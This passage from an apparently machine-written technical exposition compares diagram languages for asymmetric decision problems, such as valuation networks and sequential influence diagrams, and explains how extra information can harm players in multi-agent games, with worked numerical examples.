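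Adding the missing arcs to satisfy the definition brings the number of contexts back to 1,023, so software that adds no-forgetting arcs automatically would undo the saving. The game can be solved without these arcs because the smaller diagram has sufficient recall, the weaker condition that the divide-and-conquer algorithm relies on. Jensen and Nielsen use similar "history variables", which summarize the important features of the past, to find approximate solutions to long decision problems, whereas in the centipede game the summary is exact.

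The method works well here because one yes-or-no variable records everything that matters about the past. Crowley's other example is a television show whose contestants vote one of themselves off an island in each round. To vote sensibly, they need to know who is left, and 20 contestants can form about a million groups.

### Tables and trees inside a node

Koller and Milch warn that a naive diagram can be exponentially larger than the game tree, while Hammond and colleagues write that any game tree can be converted into a diagram of at most the same size. Both claims can be true because they assume different ways of storing probabilities and payoffs. In a naive diagram, each node has a table with a row for every combination of its parents' values. Hammond and colleagues instead store each node's probabilities or payoffs as a small tree.

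A tree-shaped specification of Ana's payoff in the centipede game first checks whether she stopped at move 1. If she did, her payoff is 2. If not, it checks whether Ben stopped at move 2, in which case her payoff is 1, and so on. Ten checks lead to 11 payoffs, the same number as in the game tree, while the table has 1,024 rows.

Such trees use context-specific independence. A variable U is independent of D in the context C = c if U has the same distribution for every value of D when C = c. If Ana stops at move 1, her payoff doesn't depend on the nine later decisions. An arc cannot show this, just as it could not show that the buyer of the drilling site needs the owner's rule in only one context.

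Crowley calculates that trees reduce the last payoff node of the six-move game from 64 entries to 21. The 21 entries come from three seven-leaf trees, one for each possible payoff, but 64 is only the number of rows in the table, and each row has three probabilities. The fair comparison is 192 entries with 21, or 64 rows with 7 leaves.

Trees can also replace some of the padding. Bielza and colleagues describe a version for single-player diagrams in which a tree for the building decision lists only the options permitted after each test result. The modeller then no longer needs the enormous loss, though the dummy value "no result" remains. Nielsen and Jensen object that the trees are not part of the diagram, so the graph does not show the problem's structure. The s-reachability test cannot use the trees either. This is one reason researchers have designed diagram languages that show the asymmetry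 explicitly.

### Turning a game tree into a diagram

Hammond and colleagues' claim about size comes with a procedure for converting a game tree into a diagram.

1. **Group the points.** Decide which chance points, or which of a player's information sets, represent the same real-world variable. Hammond and colleagues call such a group an intervention set. Its members must all have the same number of branches, and no path may pass through the group twice. A player must also know the values of the same earlier variables at every information set in the group.
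2. **Create the nodes.** Make one chance or decision node for each group. For each leaf, make one utility node per player, and merge those of the same player that have the same parents.
3. **Draw the arcs.** Draw an arc into each node from every variable that comes before it in the tree. Then delete the arcs into a decision from variables whose values the player doesn't know there.
4. **Copy the numbers.** Enter each branch's probability and each leaf's payoff under the path that leads to it.
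5. **Fill the gaps.** Some combinations of the parents' values match no path in the tree. For these, give a chance node a null value with probability 1 and a utility node a payoff of 0.

In the taxi game where the first taxi always arrives first, the tree has two decision points for the second taxi, one for each place where the first might park. If the analyst groups them into one node, the diagram has two decision nodes, three decision contexts and eight payoff entries. If the analyst keeps them separate, it has three decision nodes, five contexts and 16 payoff entries, half of which are fillers. One of the three nodes is "where to park if the first taxi is at the expensive hotel", which still includes a context where the first taxi is at the cheap one.

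Hammond and colleagues' equivalence proof ignores null contexts, which they define as contexts that can never arise or in which every player's utility is zero. Read literally, this definition doesn't cover the extra contexts in the taxi diagram, because when the first taxi parks at the cheap hotel, both taxis earn money through the other decision node. The equivalence needs a slightly broader definition, under which a context is also null if the choice there cannot change anyone's payoff. The centipede game needs the broader definition too, for contexts after someone has stopped.

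The diagram has no more probabilities and payoffs than the tree, but it can have more arcs. For the ten-move centipede game, the procedure draws 45 arcs between decisions and 110 into utility nodes, whereas the tree has 20 branches. The number of arcs grows with the square of the number of moves, which is still much slower than doubling with each move.

The grouping in step 1 requires judgement, because a tree doesn't show whether two points represent the same variable. If someone tosses two coins, the tree has two separate points for the second toss, one after heads and one after tails, and only someone who knows the situation can tell that they are the same event. By default, the procedure leaves every point or information set in its own group. This doesn't change the equilibria, but it makes the diagram larger and harder to read.

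Grouping also has limits. In the reactor problem, the company can face the building decision without a test or after a bad, good or excellent result. The analyst can group only the good and excellent results, because a bad result leaves fewer options and skipping the test leaves the company knowing less. The analyst would have to pad the tree first to get a single building node.

The analyst also has to look for independences, since step 3 draws arcs from everything that came before. In the hiring game, it draws an arc from University to the company's payoff, and the analyst can delete that arc after comparing the numbers. But the numbers don't show whether the company has no interest in degrees or the independence is a coincidence that would disappear if the payoffs changed slightly.

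A game tree may leave out some variables. The 16-leaf game tree for the Tree Killer game, for example, omits TreeDead. Converting it back to an influence diagram gives Alice and Bob one utility node each, with four parents and 16 rows per node, whereas the original diagram needed six payoff entries for Alice and four for Bob. To restore the original, the analyst has to know that both neighbours care about whether Bob's tree survives.

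## Which diagrams were designed for uneven problems, and how do they compare?

From the early 1990s, researchers designed diagram languages that represent uneven problems with less padding than an ordinary influence diagram, or none. The languages differ mainly in whether the modeller records the unevenness inside the nodes, in extra nodes, on the arcs, or in a second graph laid over the first. All of them are for problems with a single decision maker.

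The usual test case is the reactor problem, which first appeared in Covaliu and Oliver (1995), *Representation and Solution of Decision Problems Using Sequential Decision Diagrams*. Bielza and Shenoy (1999), in *A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems*, modified the problem and solved it with a decision tree and three newer languages. In this problem, the probability of each test result depends on how the advanced reactor would turn out.

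| Advanced reactor | Bad | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would work | 0 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| Would have a limited accident | 0.288 | 0.565 | 0.147 |
| Would have a major accident | 0.313 | 0.437 | 0.250 |

### Trees inside the nodes

In 1993, Smith, Holtzman and Matheson proposed leaving the graph unchanged and storing each node's probabilities, options or payoffs as a small tree, which they called a distribution tree.

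In the reactor problem, the tree for Result first branches on whether the company ran the test. If not, the value is "no result" with probability 1, and the branch ends. If so, the tree branches on the reactor's condition and gives the probabilities above. The tree holds 9 probabilities, while a full table has 24. The tree for Build has four paths instead of eight contexts. The paths for no test, a good result and an excellent result share one list of three options, and the path for a bad result leads to a list of two.

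Bielza and Shenoy's main objection is that the modeller has to enter the same fact in several places. For example, the trees for both Result and Build must reflect that a skipped test gives no result. If the modeller forgets to cut an impossible path from one tree, the program does unnecessary work, and cutting a possible path by mistake makes the trees contradict each other. The solver does some unnecessary work even when the trees are correct. It removes the advanced reactor's outcome before it reaches the Build decision, so it calculates the average loss from an advanced reactor after a bad result, $7.2 billion, even though the regulator forbids building one in that case.

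Qi and colleagues first presented their method in 1994. It attaches to each decision a function that lists the permitted options in each context. In their used-car problem, the function for the second test includes testing the differential only if the buyer has tested the transmission. Their solver builds a decision tree from the diagram, starting at the root. It drops every branch with probability zero and includes only permitted options, so it never reaches impossible contexts.

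The car costs $1,000 and would be worth $1,100 without defects. With probability 0.8 it has one defect, which costs $40 to repair, and with probability 0.2 it is a lemon with six defects, which cost $200 in total to repair. For $60, the dealer offers a guarantee that covers the full repair cost for a lemon and half the cost for a better car. The best plan is to pay $13 to test the fuel and electrical systems, then buy without the guarantee if the test finds no defects and with the guarantee if it finds any. This plan earns $32.87 on average, compared with $28 for buying without a test.

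### Constraints as separate nodes

Shenoy's valuation networks represent constraints as separate nodes instead of including them in the other tables. A valuation network has one node for each variable and one for each table, and lines without arrows connect each table to the variables it covers. A third kind of table, the indicator valuation, lists the permitted combinations of values. Arrows between variables represent only information. An arrow from a chance variable to a decision means that the decision maker knows the variable's value when choosing, and an arrow in the opposite direction means that they do not.

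The reactor network has two indicator valuations. One covers Test, Result and Build and permits 11 of their 24 combinations. It encodes the regulator's ban and the rule that only a test gives a result. The other covers Result and the condition of the advanced reactor and excludes one combination, a bad result for a reactor that would work. The modeller states each constraint once, and the solver uses the two valuations to work out which combinations of any group of variables are possible.

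The drawback is that some tables are hard to interpret. The probability table for Result covers only Result and the reactor's condition. For a reactor that would work, its entries are 1 for "no result", 0.182 for "good" and 0.818 for "excellent", which add up to 2. They become ordinary probabilities only when combined with the constraint that links Result to Test.

Valuation networks also cannot show when a variable is irrelevant. The outcome of a conventional reactor matters only if the company builds one, but the payoff table must list it for all three building options, with zeros for the other two. Removing that outcome therefore takes 9 arithmetic operations, compared with 3 for distribution trees, and removing the advanced reactor's outcome takes 80, compared with 39. But valuation networks accept probability models that are not Bayesian networks, such as some that statisticians estimate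 from data.

### Drawing the order of events

Covaliu and Oliver's sequential decision diagram is a compressed decision tree. Each variable appears once, and arcs show what can come next, with labels giving the conditions. In the reactor problem, an arc labelled "test" runs from Test to Result, and an arc labelled "no test" runs directly from Test to Build. From Build, one arc leads to the advanced reactor's outcome, another to the conventional reactor's outcome, and a third straight to the payoff if the company builds nothing. The label on the advanced reactor's arc also includes the condition that the company can't take it after a bad result. The diagram's six paths represent all 21 paths of the decision tree, and Result needs no dummy value.

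The sequential diagram has no probabilities, so the modeller also draws an influence diagram, which can order events differently. The reactor's condition comes before the test result in the influence diagram, because it affects the result, but last in the sequential diagram, because the company learns it only after building. The modeller must first reverse an arc with Bayes' rule, which turns the engineers' numbers into the chance of each result (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) and the chance of each outcome given the result. These probabilities go into a "formulation table", which lists for every node the possible histories, the options or probabilities, and the next node.

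| | Distribution trees | Valuation network | Sequential decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Ordinary influence diagram | Variables, with a node for each table and constraint | Order of events, with a separate influence diagram |
| Place of the regulator's ban | Tree inside Build | List of permitted combinations | Label on an arc |
| Dummy value "no result" | Yes | Yes | Only in the influence diagram |
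| Probabilities of test results | As the engineers give them | As the engineers give them | Converted by Bayes' rule |
| Missing from the representation | Any sign of unevenness in the graph | That some outcomes matter only after some choices | That a working reactor never gives a bad result |

Bielza and Shenoy compared the methods by how each stores a problem's unevenness, how much calculation it needs and how well it handles different probability models and payoffs. They found that no method was best overall. They recommended decision trees for small problems, distribution trees if the probabilities form a Bayesian network, and valuation networks if they do not. They would use sequential decision diagrams only for problems that need no Bayesian revision and in which each part of the payoff depends on one variable.

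This last verdict partly reflects the choice of test. Bielza and Shenoy had changed the reactor problem so that it requires Bayesian revision and has payoffs that depend on two variables at once. Shenoy had also invented valuation networks. Still, the weaknesses they identified were real, and later designers set out to fix them.

### Combining the two ideas

In *Sequential Valuation Networks*, Demirer and Shenoy draw the order of events as Covaliu and Oliver do, and attach the tables to the same graph, as in a valuation network. A table needs entries only for cases where the arcs lead to its variables. The reactor problem therefore takes 8 payoffs and 13 probabilities, compared with 44 and 29 in the padded influence diagram. The modeller enters the engineers' probabilities unchanged and does not have to draw a second diagram.

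The solver splits the problem into eight subproblems, one for each path or part of a path from the first decision, and works backwards through them. Demirer and Shenoy's calculation still unnecessarily includes the $7.2 billion loss from the forbidden reactor, because the ban is in a different subproblem from the one where the advanced reactor's value is worked out. They conjecture that their language can represent every uneven problem without dummy values.

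Nielsen and Jensen's asymmetric influence diagrams, from 2000, instead add conditions to the nodes and information arcs of an influence diagram. In their example, a man called Joe is deciding whether to ask a woman for a date. If she accepts, she chooses between a film and a restaurant, and Joe picks the film or the menu. If he doesn't ask, or she declines, he chooses between a nightclub and television. The node for the nightclub decision is labelled with the condition "did not ask, or she declined". If a node's label is false, the node drops out of the problem, and so does every node that can be reached from it without following an information arc or an arc out of a decision to make a test.

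This rule would always remove the node for Joe's satisfaction at the end of the evening. His satisfaction depends on the film or on the menu, so the node has both as parents. He never chooses both, so one parent always drops out. Nielsen and Jensen solve this by adding the value "no decision" to both parents, the kind of dummy value their language is supposed to avoid.

### Leaving the order open

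In the physician's diabetes problem, suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, that untreated diabetes costs 100, and that treatment costs 20 and always works. The blood test costs 4 and is always right. The urine test costs 1 and is positive for 80% of diabetics and 10% of other patients.

If the blood test must come first, the best plan is to use it alone, which costs 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 on average. If the physician can start with the urine test, it is better to do so and order the blood test only for the 17% of patients who test positive. This lowers the average cost to 1 + 0.17 × 4 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.28, where the last term is for diabetics whom the urine test misses. With more tests, the best next test can depend on the results so far, so the best order can differ between patients.

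Jensen and Vomlelová (2002), in *Unconstrained influence diagrams*, leave the order of decisions out of the diagram. Each test has a decision node with two options, and its result has a double border, which means that the decision maker can observe it after making all the decisions upstream of it. Because the order is not fixed, a solution must specify both which decision to make next in each situation and which option to choose.

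Their example is a king who sets his daughter's suitor three tasks. The king may retire or start a war at any time, but cannot start a war after retiring or allow the wedding before the third task. The solver builds a graph of the possible orders of decisions and observations, and keeps it small with two rules. Delaying a free observation never helps, so the king should make each one as soon as he can. Two decisions can swap places if he learns nothing between them. The solver then works backwards through the graph, and where several orders meet, it keeps the one with the highest expected utility, as in the physician's choice between 5.28 and 6.

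Jensen and Vomlelová's program solved the king's problem in 30 seconds. When decisions could be made in any order, it took eight minutes to solve a problem with nine decisions and ran out of memory with ten. Each extra decision roughly doubles the number of nodes in the graph of orders. An unconstrained diagram makes the problem easy to draw, but the solver must still handle the many possible orders. The diagram also still needs the value "no result" for a test that the physician skips.

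### Two graphs on the same nodes

Sequential influence diagrams (Jensen, Nielsen and Shenoy, 2006) combine most of these devices. Solid arcs represent probabilities and payoffs, as in an influence diagram. Dashed arcs over the same nodes represent the order of events and carry conditions like those in a sequential decision diagram. A dotted outline around a group of nodes means that the decision maker can choose the order within the group.

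Jensen and colleagues' diagram of the reactor problem has the same dashed arcs as Covaliu and Oliver's, except that none lead to an end point. Its solid arcs form the engineers' model, with no dummy value. In the diabetes diagram, a dotted outline contains both tests and their results, and a single dashed arc leads from the outline to the treatment decision. Jensen and colleagues leave table entries undefined for combinations that make no sense, which distinguishes meaningless events from events with probability zero.

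The dashed arcs may form a loop, as long as the conditions on the arcs break the loop in every play. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment today, but the test result may be delayed. One dashed arc runs from the result to the treatment, with the condition "no delay", and another runs from the treatment to the result, with the condition "delay". Once the doctor knows whether there is a delay, only one of the arcs remains.

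To solve a diagram, the program takes the first variable that appears in a condition, fixes each of its values in turn, and repeats this until every remaining problem is even. It can also merge identical problems. For example, Joe faces the same choice of evening whether he never asks for a date or asks and is turned down, so the program needs to solve that choice only once.

### Links that restrict and reveal

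Decision analysis networks keep a single graph and attach the conditions to its links. Díez, Luque and colleagues (2014) developed them in *Decision analysis networks* while working on how to find out whether a lung cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in the chest. Doctors can choose among several scans and biopsies for this and do them in many different orders.

A link in such a network can carry a restriction, which is a pair of values that cannot occur together. In the reactor problem, a restriction on the link from Result to Build excludes the pair "bad" and "advanced". If one value of a parent excludes every value of its child, the child does not exist in that case. For example, a skipped test has no result. A link can also carry a revelation condition, which lists the values of the parent that make the child's value known. For example, ordering a blood test reveals its result. The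 modeller separately marks variables that the decision maker knows from the start, such as a patient's symptom.

These networks have no information arcs. The decision maker is assumed to remember everything, so a revealed variable stays known for all later decisions. Díez and colleagues define a network's meaning by a procedure that turns it into a decision tree.

1. If some variables are already known, branch on one of them.
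2. Otherwise, if one decision must come before all the others, branch on that.
3. If several decisions could come first, add a choice of which to make first.
4. When no decisions remain, branch on the variables that nobody has observed, and finally add up the payoffs.

After each branch, the procedure deletes the values that the restrictions rule out and marks the newly revealed variables as known. This makes the definition precise, but the tree grows too fast to be practical for large problems. Díez and colleagues therefore also split networks into even parts or used a graph of orders like Jensen and Vomlelová's, and they solved problems with up to 12 tests.

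### What the comparisons found

Bielza and colleagues compared several of these languages in 2011 on the diabetes problem, mainly by counting dummy values and extra variables and by considering how the drawings would grow with more tests. The unconstrained diagram has two options for each test decision where the ordinary influence diagram has three, three values for each result instead of five, and two parents for each result instead of three. The sequential valuation network has no dummy values, but its arcs must show every possible order, which would become complicated with ten tests. The sequential influence diagram avoids both problems, and they judged it the most efficient of the three. Shenoy, who had helped design two of the languages, also took part in this comparison.

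Díez and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2014. They compared seven languages by whether each needs dummy values, a fixed order of decisions, or information arcs, and only their own networks needed none of these. Their table is unfair to some of the rivals. It lists asymmetric influence diagrams as requiring a fixed order, although Nielsen and Jensen allow loops that earlier events break. For sequential valuation networks, they cite Shenoy's older valuation networks, and so miss that the newer language can vary the order.

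They also call sequential influence diagrams unsuitable for problems with an open order, because information arcs would clutter them. The published diabetes diagram doesn't support this. Each additional test would add a decision, a result and a dashed arc between them inside the dotted outline, so the drawing would grow steadily. Their other complaint is that two overlaid graphs are hard to build and explain to experts. This is plausible, but neither comparison tested it on users.

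The diagrams differ more clearly in their software. In 1999, Bielza and Shenoy knew of no program for asymmetric valuation networks, sequential decision diagrams or the distribution trees that Smith and colleagues defined. In 2011, Bielza and colleagues knew of no commercial tool for sequential decision diagrams, unconstrained diagrams, sequential valuation networks or sequential influence diagrams. A research program, Elvira, could solve unconstrained diagrams, but its interface for drawing them was immature. Decision analysis networks came with a free program, OpenMarkov, and with models of lung cancer and of when to implant an artificial knee. Díez and colleagues wrote that nobody had used any of the rival languages for a real application. In the final version of the work, *Decision analysis networks* (2018), Bermejo, Díez Vegas and Luque Gallego suggest that these networks might replace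 influence diagrams as the standard tool.

Some real problems are hard for all of these languages. Bielza and colleagues used an ordinary influence diagram to model the treatment of jaundice in newborn babies at a Madrid hospital. Doctors there wait at least six hours between reviews of the treatment, so the first version had 12 identical decisions. But no baby may have more than two exchange transfusions, each transfusion must come between sessions of light therapy, and many babies need only one or two stages. The team made the model manageable by redefining the options as whole sequences of treatment, which left five decisions. Even then, the solver had to check some limits on the whole course of treatment separately. Building the model led the hospital to use far fewer aggressive treatments, mostly because the doctors had to think through their options.

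| Language | Options and events that depend on the past | Varying order of decisions | Where the diagram shows what is known | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution trees | Yes, inside the nodes | No | Information arcs | One; multi-agent diagrams can use similar trees |
| Qi and colleagues' extended diagrams | Options only; results need dummy values | No | Information arcs | One |
| Valuation networks | Mostly, with dummy values | No | Arrows between variables | One |
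| Sequential decision diagrams | Yes | No | Order along labelled arcs | One |
| Sequential valuation networks | Yes | Yes, with every order drawn | Order along labelled arcs | One |
| Asymmetric influence diagrams | Yes, with an occasional dummy value | Yes, if earlier events fix it | Labelled information arcs | One |
| Unconstrained influence diagrams | Only with dummy values | Yes, left open | Double borders and the decisions upstream | One |
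| Sequential influence diagrams | Yes | Yes, left open or fixed by events | Dashed arcs and dotted outlines | One |
| Decision analysis networks | Yes | Yes, left open | Revelation links and marked variables | One |

### What would change with several players

The solution methods for these languages depend on one decision maker who remembers everything. A solver can treat "good result" and "bad result" as separate problems because the company knows which one it faces. In the Tree Killer game, Bob cannot treat "Alice poisoned the tree" and "Alice left it alone" as separate problems, because he cannot tell them apart and must follow the same rule in both. Choosing the best order by comparing expected utilities also requires a single utility function. Two players may prefer different orders, so the game must specify who moves when.

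Some of the devices would still be useful in games. In the taxi game where the expensive hotel has room for only one taxi, a restriction on the link between the two decisions would remove the impossible move and, as a result, the false equilibrium of the padded diagram. In the game where a coin decides which taxi arrives first, a diagram containing a loop with the conditions "heads" and "tails" would need one decision node per taxi instead of two. A sequential decision diagram of the ten-move centipede game would be a row of ten decisions, each with an arc for "continue" to the next and an arc for "stop" to the end.

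Backward induction solves all three games, because every player sees all the earlier moves. In a game with hidden moves, the modeller would also have to show who learns what. An information arc already shows this, since it ends at a decision that belongs to one player. A revelation link ends at the variable it reveals, so it would need an extra label naming the players who see it.

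## Can a player be harmed by knowing more?

The seismic test was worth buying because its result could change the wildcatter's mind about drilling. If the result had been free, the wildcatter could only have gained from seeing it. In a game, however, a player can end up worse off by learning something, because the other players may change what they do when they know the player has learned it.

### Why one decision maker never loses

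Adding an information arc to a decision splits each old decision context into several, one for each value of the new variable. Every old decision rule is still available, because the decision maker can ignore the new variable. The available policies therefore include all the old ones, so the best policy's expected utility cannot be lower than before.

The value of information is the best expected utility of the diagram with the arc minus that of the diagram without it, as in *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013). For the seismic result it is about $12,500, the highest price at which the test was worth buying. For a cautious wildcatter the difference only approximates that price, because paying the fee changes how much risk they can take.

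The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result about noisy signals. As Bertschinger and colleagues explain, a change to a signal can never help a single decision maker, whatever the problem, exactly when it amounts to adding further noise. These results assume that the decision maker can ignore a signal without losing anything. The single-agent models in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* include limits on memory, so the assumption need not hold there.

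Some observations cannot improve a decision, and the arcs can be enough to tell which ones, without any numbers. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues gave a test for diagrams with one decision. Observing X at decision D can help only if an open path leads from X to a utility node downstream of D when D and everything else observed there are treated as known. The seismic result passes the test at Drill because a path runs from Result through Oil to the profit.

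With several decisions, the analyst has to apply the relevance test repeatedly. Suppose the wildcatter knows the day of the week at both decisions. The day is irrelevant at Drill, so the analyst first deletes the arc from the day to Drill. Until then, the day seems to matter for Test, because a path runs from it through Drill to the profit, and someone who drills only on Mondays should test only on Mondays. Once the arc is gone, no open path connects the day to the profit at Test, so the analyst can delete the second arc too.

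Nilsson and Lauritzen used this kind of pruning in 2000. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves that it finds every worthless observation that can be identified from the graph alone. If the arc from a chance variable survives, some choice of tables makes that observation valuable, though with other tables it may be worthless. For example, if every drilling outcome paid $31,000 more, the wildcatter would drill even after the worst seismic result, and the test would have no value.

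The proof covers soluble diagrams, in which the decision maker remembers the past observations that matter. For insoluble diagrams, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove that some of the conditions in a proposed criterion for when an observation cannot matter are necessary, so an observation can matter if one of these conditions fails. It is still not known whether the remaining conditions are necessary.

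### A card that is better left face down

A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 names a colour, and player 2 hears it and then names one too. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

When neither player has seen the card, player 2 gets $2 by copying player 1 and an expected 0.5 × $6 = $3 by naming the other colour. Player 2 therefore names the other colour, and each player expects $3.

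Now suppose player 1 looks at the card and player 2 knows that player 1 has looked. Naming the true colour is no worse for player 1 than lying, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore trusts the colour player 1 names and copies it, since naming the other colour would earn player 2 nothing. Each gets $2, and every equilibrium has the same payoffs. Player 1 would like to promise to ignore the card, but player 2 has no reason to believe the promise.

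If player 1 looks secretly, player 2 still names the other colour. Player 1 names the true colour and gets $6, and player 2 gets nothing.

| Who has seen the card | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Player 1, openly | $2 | $2 |
| Player 1, secretly | $6 | $0 |
| Player 2, openly | $1 | $4 |
| Both, openly | $2 | $2 |

An outsider who knew the colour could produce any row of this table by choosing whom to tell, and how openly. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir's *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, which game theorists often cite for games in which information hurts, analyses such an outsider, called the "maven". It examines which outcomes the maven can make a game's only equilibrium by passing on information.

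### How common is the harm?

Seeing another player's move can also hurt a player. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns $16. If one firm (the follower) sees the other's output before choosing, the other (the leader) makes 6 units, because the follower's best reply is to make only 3. The leader earns $18 and the follower $9. The follower would prefer not to have seen the leader's output, but once it has, it cannot credibly act as if it hadn't. Bertschinger and colleagues use this model, the Cournot duopoly, to show how information can hurt the player who receives it.

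Games add two complications that a single decision maker does not face. All the players may react to a change in one player's information, and a game may have several equilibria before and after the change, with no obvious way to pair them up. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, an early attempt to bring the value of information from decision analysis into games, already dealt with the first complication by treating competitors as part of the environment that an experiment may change.

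To get around the second problem, Bertschinger and colleagues follow one equilibrium through very small changes to the game. Let θ be the numbers that specify the game, V(θ) a player's expected utility at the equilibrium, and f(θ) the amount of information the player receives. For a small change in the direction δ, the marginal value of information is

(∇V · δ) / (∇f · δ)

which is the change in utility per unit of added information. They prove that almost every game allows changes for which this is negative, unless the modeller restricts which changes count. The geometry makes this plausible. Unless the two gradients happen to point in the same direction, some change raises f and lowers V.

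This theorem concerns the quantity of information, so it does not mean that learning more can harm every player. Even a single decision maker can do worse with more information, measured in bits. A report on whether the drilling site is wet (as opposed to dry or soaking) carries 0.88 bits but is worth nothing, because the wildcatter would drill either way. The consultant's report on whether the site is soaking was worth $20,000, although it carries only 0.72 bits. The wildcatter would lose by giving up the consultant's report for the other one, but never by receiving either as an addition.

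In the card game, player 1's expected payoff rises with better information up to a point, then drops. Suppose player 1 gets a blurred look at the card and sees its colour correctly with probability a, which both players know. If a is below 2/3, player 2 does best to name the other colour, and player 1 expects $6a, which rises from $3 with no information to almost $4. Once a passes 2/3, player 2 switches to copying and both get $2, which is less than player 1 expects with no information.

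More information cannot harm a player in a two-player zero-sum game, because the player's equilibrium payoff is the most they can guarantee, and extra information cannot reduce that amount. Ben, for example, expects $0.75 when Ana's hands are closed and $1 when they are open. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies another class, in which everyone benefits from more information. In these games, a single outcome under the better information is best for all the players. The simplest case is teammates who share one payoff. The card game is not in this class, because each player's best outcome is the other's worst.

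Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe games with a single equilibrium, in which the better-informed player earns less than a poorly informed rival. The better-informed player knows more about the facts but may be less certain of what the rival will do.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to the usual account of such harm because it compares equilibria of two different games. When player 1 looks at the card openly, player 2 learns that player 1 has seen it. Neyman places both situations inside one larger game and proves that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves. In the card game, this condition holds when player 1 looks secretly, which raises player 1's payoff from $3 to $6. The argument correctly attributes the harm to what player 2 learns, but it does not help a player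 who cannot look secretly.

### Two situations, one diagram

The multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) for the card game has a chance node for the card, and a decision node and a utility node for each player. Arcs run from the card and both decisions to both utility nodes, and from player 1's decision to player 2's. If player 1 looks at the card, whether openly or secretly, we add the same arc from the card to player 1's decision.

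Solving this diagram gives each player $2, the same as the open look, because the definition of equilibrium assumes that both players know the whole diagram, including the new arc. A game tree has the same limitation, since its information sets show only what player 1 knows about the card.

The new arc changes which rules matter. If player 1 names a colour without looking, the colour is no evidence about the card, so player 2 does not rely on player 1's rule. If player 1 looks first, player 2 does rely on it, just as Ben relies on Ana's rule when she bets on a card that he cannot see. Player 2 needs to notice this change to respond to it, and the diagram cannot show whether player 2 has noticed.

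### Changes before and after the players choose

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds the players' decision rules to the graph. In a mechanised diagram, every node has an extra parent. A decision's extra parent represents its decision rule, and a chance or utility node's represents its table. Arrows run into each decision-rule node from the tables and other decision rules that the player needs to know to choose well.

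Before player 1 looks at the card, player 2's rule has arrows from the card's table and player 2's payoffs. Player 1's rule has arrows from the card's table, player 1's payoffs and player 2's rule. After looking, player 1 no longer needs the card's table, so the arrow from the table to player 1's rule disappears. A new arrow runs from player 1's rule to player 2's, so the two rules now form a cycle.

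These arrows assume that players choose well in every context, including those that never arise. Under plain Nash equilibrium, player 2 could plan anything for a colour that player 1 never names, so player 1's rule would have an arrow into player 2's even before the look. The modeller therefore has to state how players choose. Hammond and colleagues call these assumptions rationality relations, which can also describe players who settle for a nearly optimal rule. A rational outcome is a set of rules that satisfies all the relations.

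A causal game is a MAID whose arcs represent causal effects, whatever rules the players follow. We can therefore calculate the effect of an outside change, such as fixing a variable's value or replacing its table, by altering only that part of the model.

In a game, the effect also depends on whether the players can respond. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives the example of a supply chain in which one firm's production breaks down. What happens next depends on how the other firms adapt, and so on whether they know about it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change:

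- A pre-policy change happens before the players choose their policies, and they know about it. The modeller alters the game and then solves it.
- A post-policy change happens after they have chosen. The modeller solves the original game and then alters it.

This separates the open look at the card from the secret one. For the open look, we add the arc from the card to player 1's decision and solve the game, which gives each player $2. For the secret look, we solve the game without the arc, so player 2 plans to name the other colour. We then replace player 1's rule with "name the true colour", which gives player 1 $6 and player 2 nothing.

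Hammond and colleagues apply the distinction to the hiring game, with different payoffs from before. Half the workers are hard-working. A job is worth 5 to any worker, and going to university lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. The company gains 3 by hiring a hard-working person, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. Suppose someone forces every worker to go to university.

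If the company knows this, a degree is no evidence of hard work. Hiring everyone gives it an average payoff of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and rejecting everyone gives it −0.5, so it hires everyone. The worker's expected payoff is then 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If the company does not know, it keeps its old rule. In one equilibrium of the original game, nobody studies and the company hires all non-graduates, so its plan for graduates is arbitrary. The worker's expected payoff is now −1.5 if the company planned to reject graduates and 3.5 if it planned to hire them.

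### Changes that only some players see

No player can respond to a post-policy change, so we had to supply player 1's new rule ourselves. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each player to see a different set of changes. Its method handles the secret look as follows.

1. Solve the original game and fix player 2's rule, which is to name the other colour.
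2. Add the arc from the card to player 1's decision.
3. Let player 1 choose a best response in the altered game, which is to name the true colour.

They prove that some ordered sequence of changes can represent any combination of who sees what, if the modeller may undo a change before the next player chooses. They also build every change from four basic ones: altering a variable's table, altering a rule or how a player chooses it, adding a variable, and removing one.

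Their method also covers commitment, in which a player fixes a policy before the game starts. They use an example from Letchford and Conitzer, with the leader's payoff listed first.

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader plays top, which is better whatever the follower does, and the follower plays left. The leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. The leader can do even better by committing to play top with probability 2/3. The follower then expects 2/3 from either move, and if the follower plays right, the leader expects about 3.67. Learning the leader's plan therefore leaves the follower worse off than when both move at once.

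A secret commitment does not help the leader because the follower still plays left. Mishra and colleagues write that a leader who secretly commits to bottom gets 2, but the payoffs above give 1. The leader would have done better not to commit.

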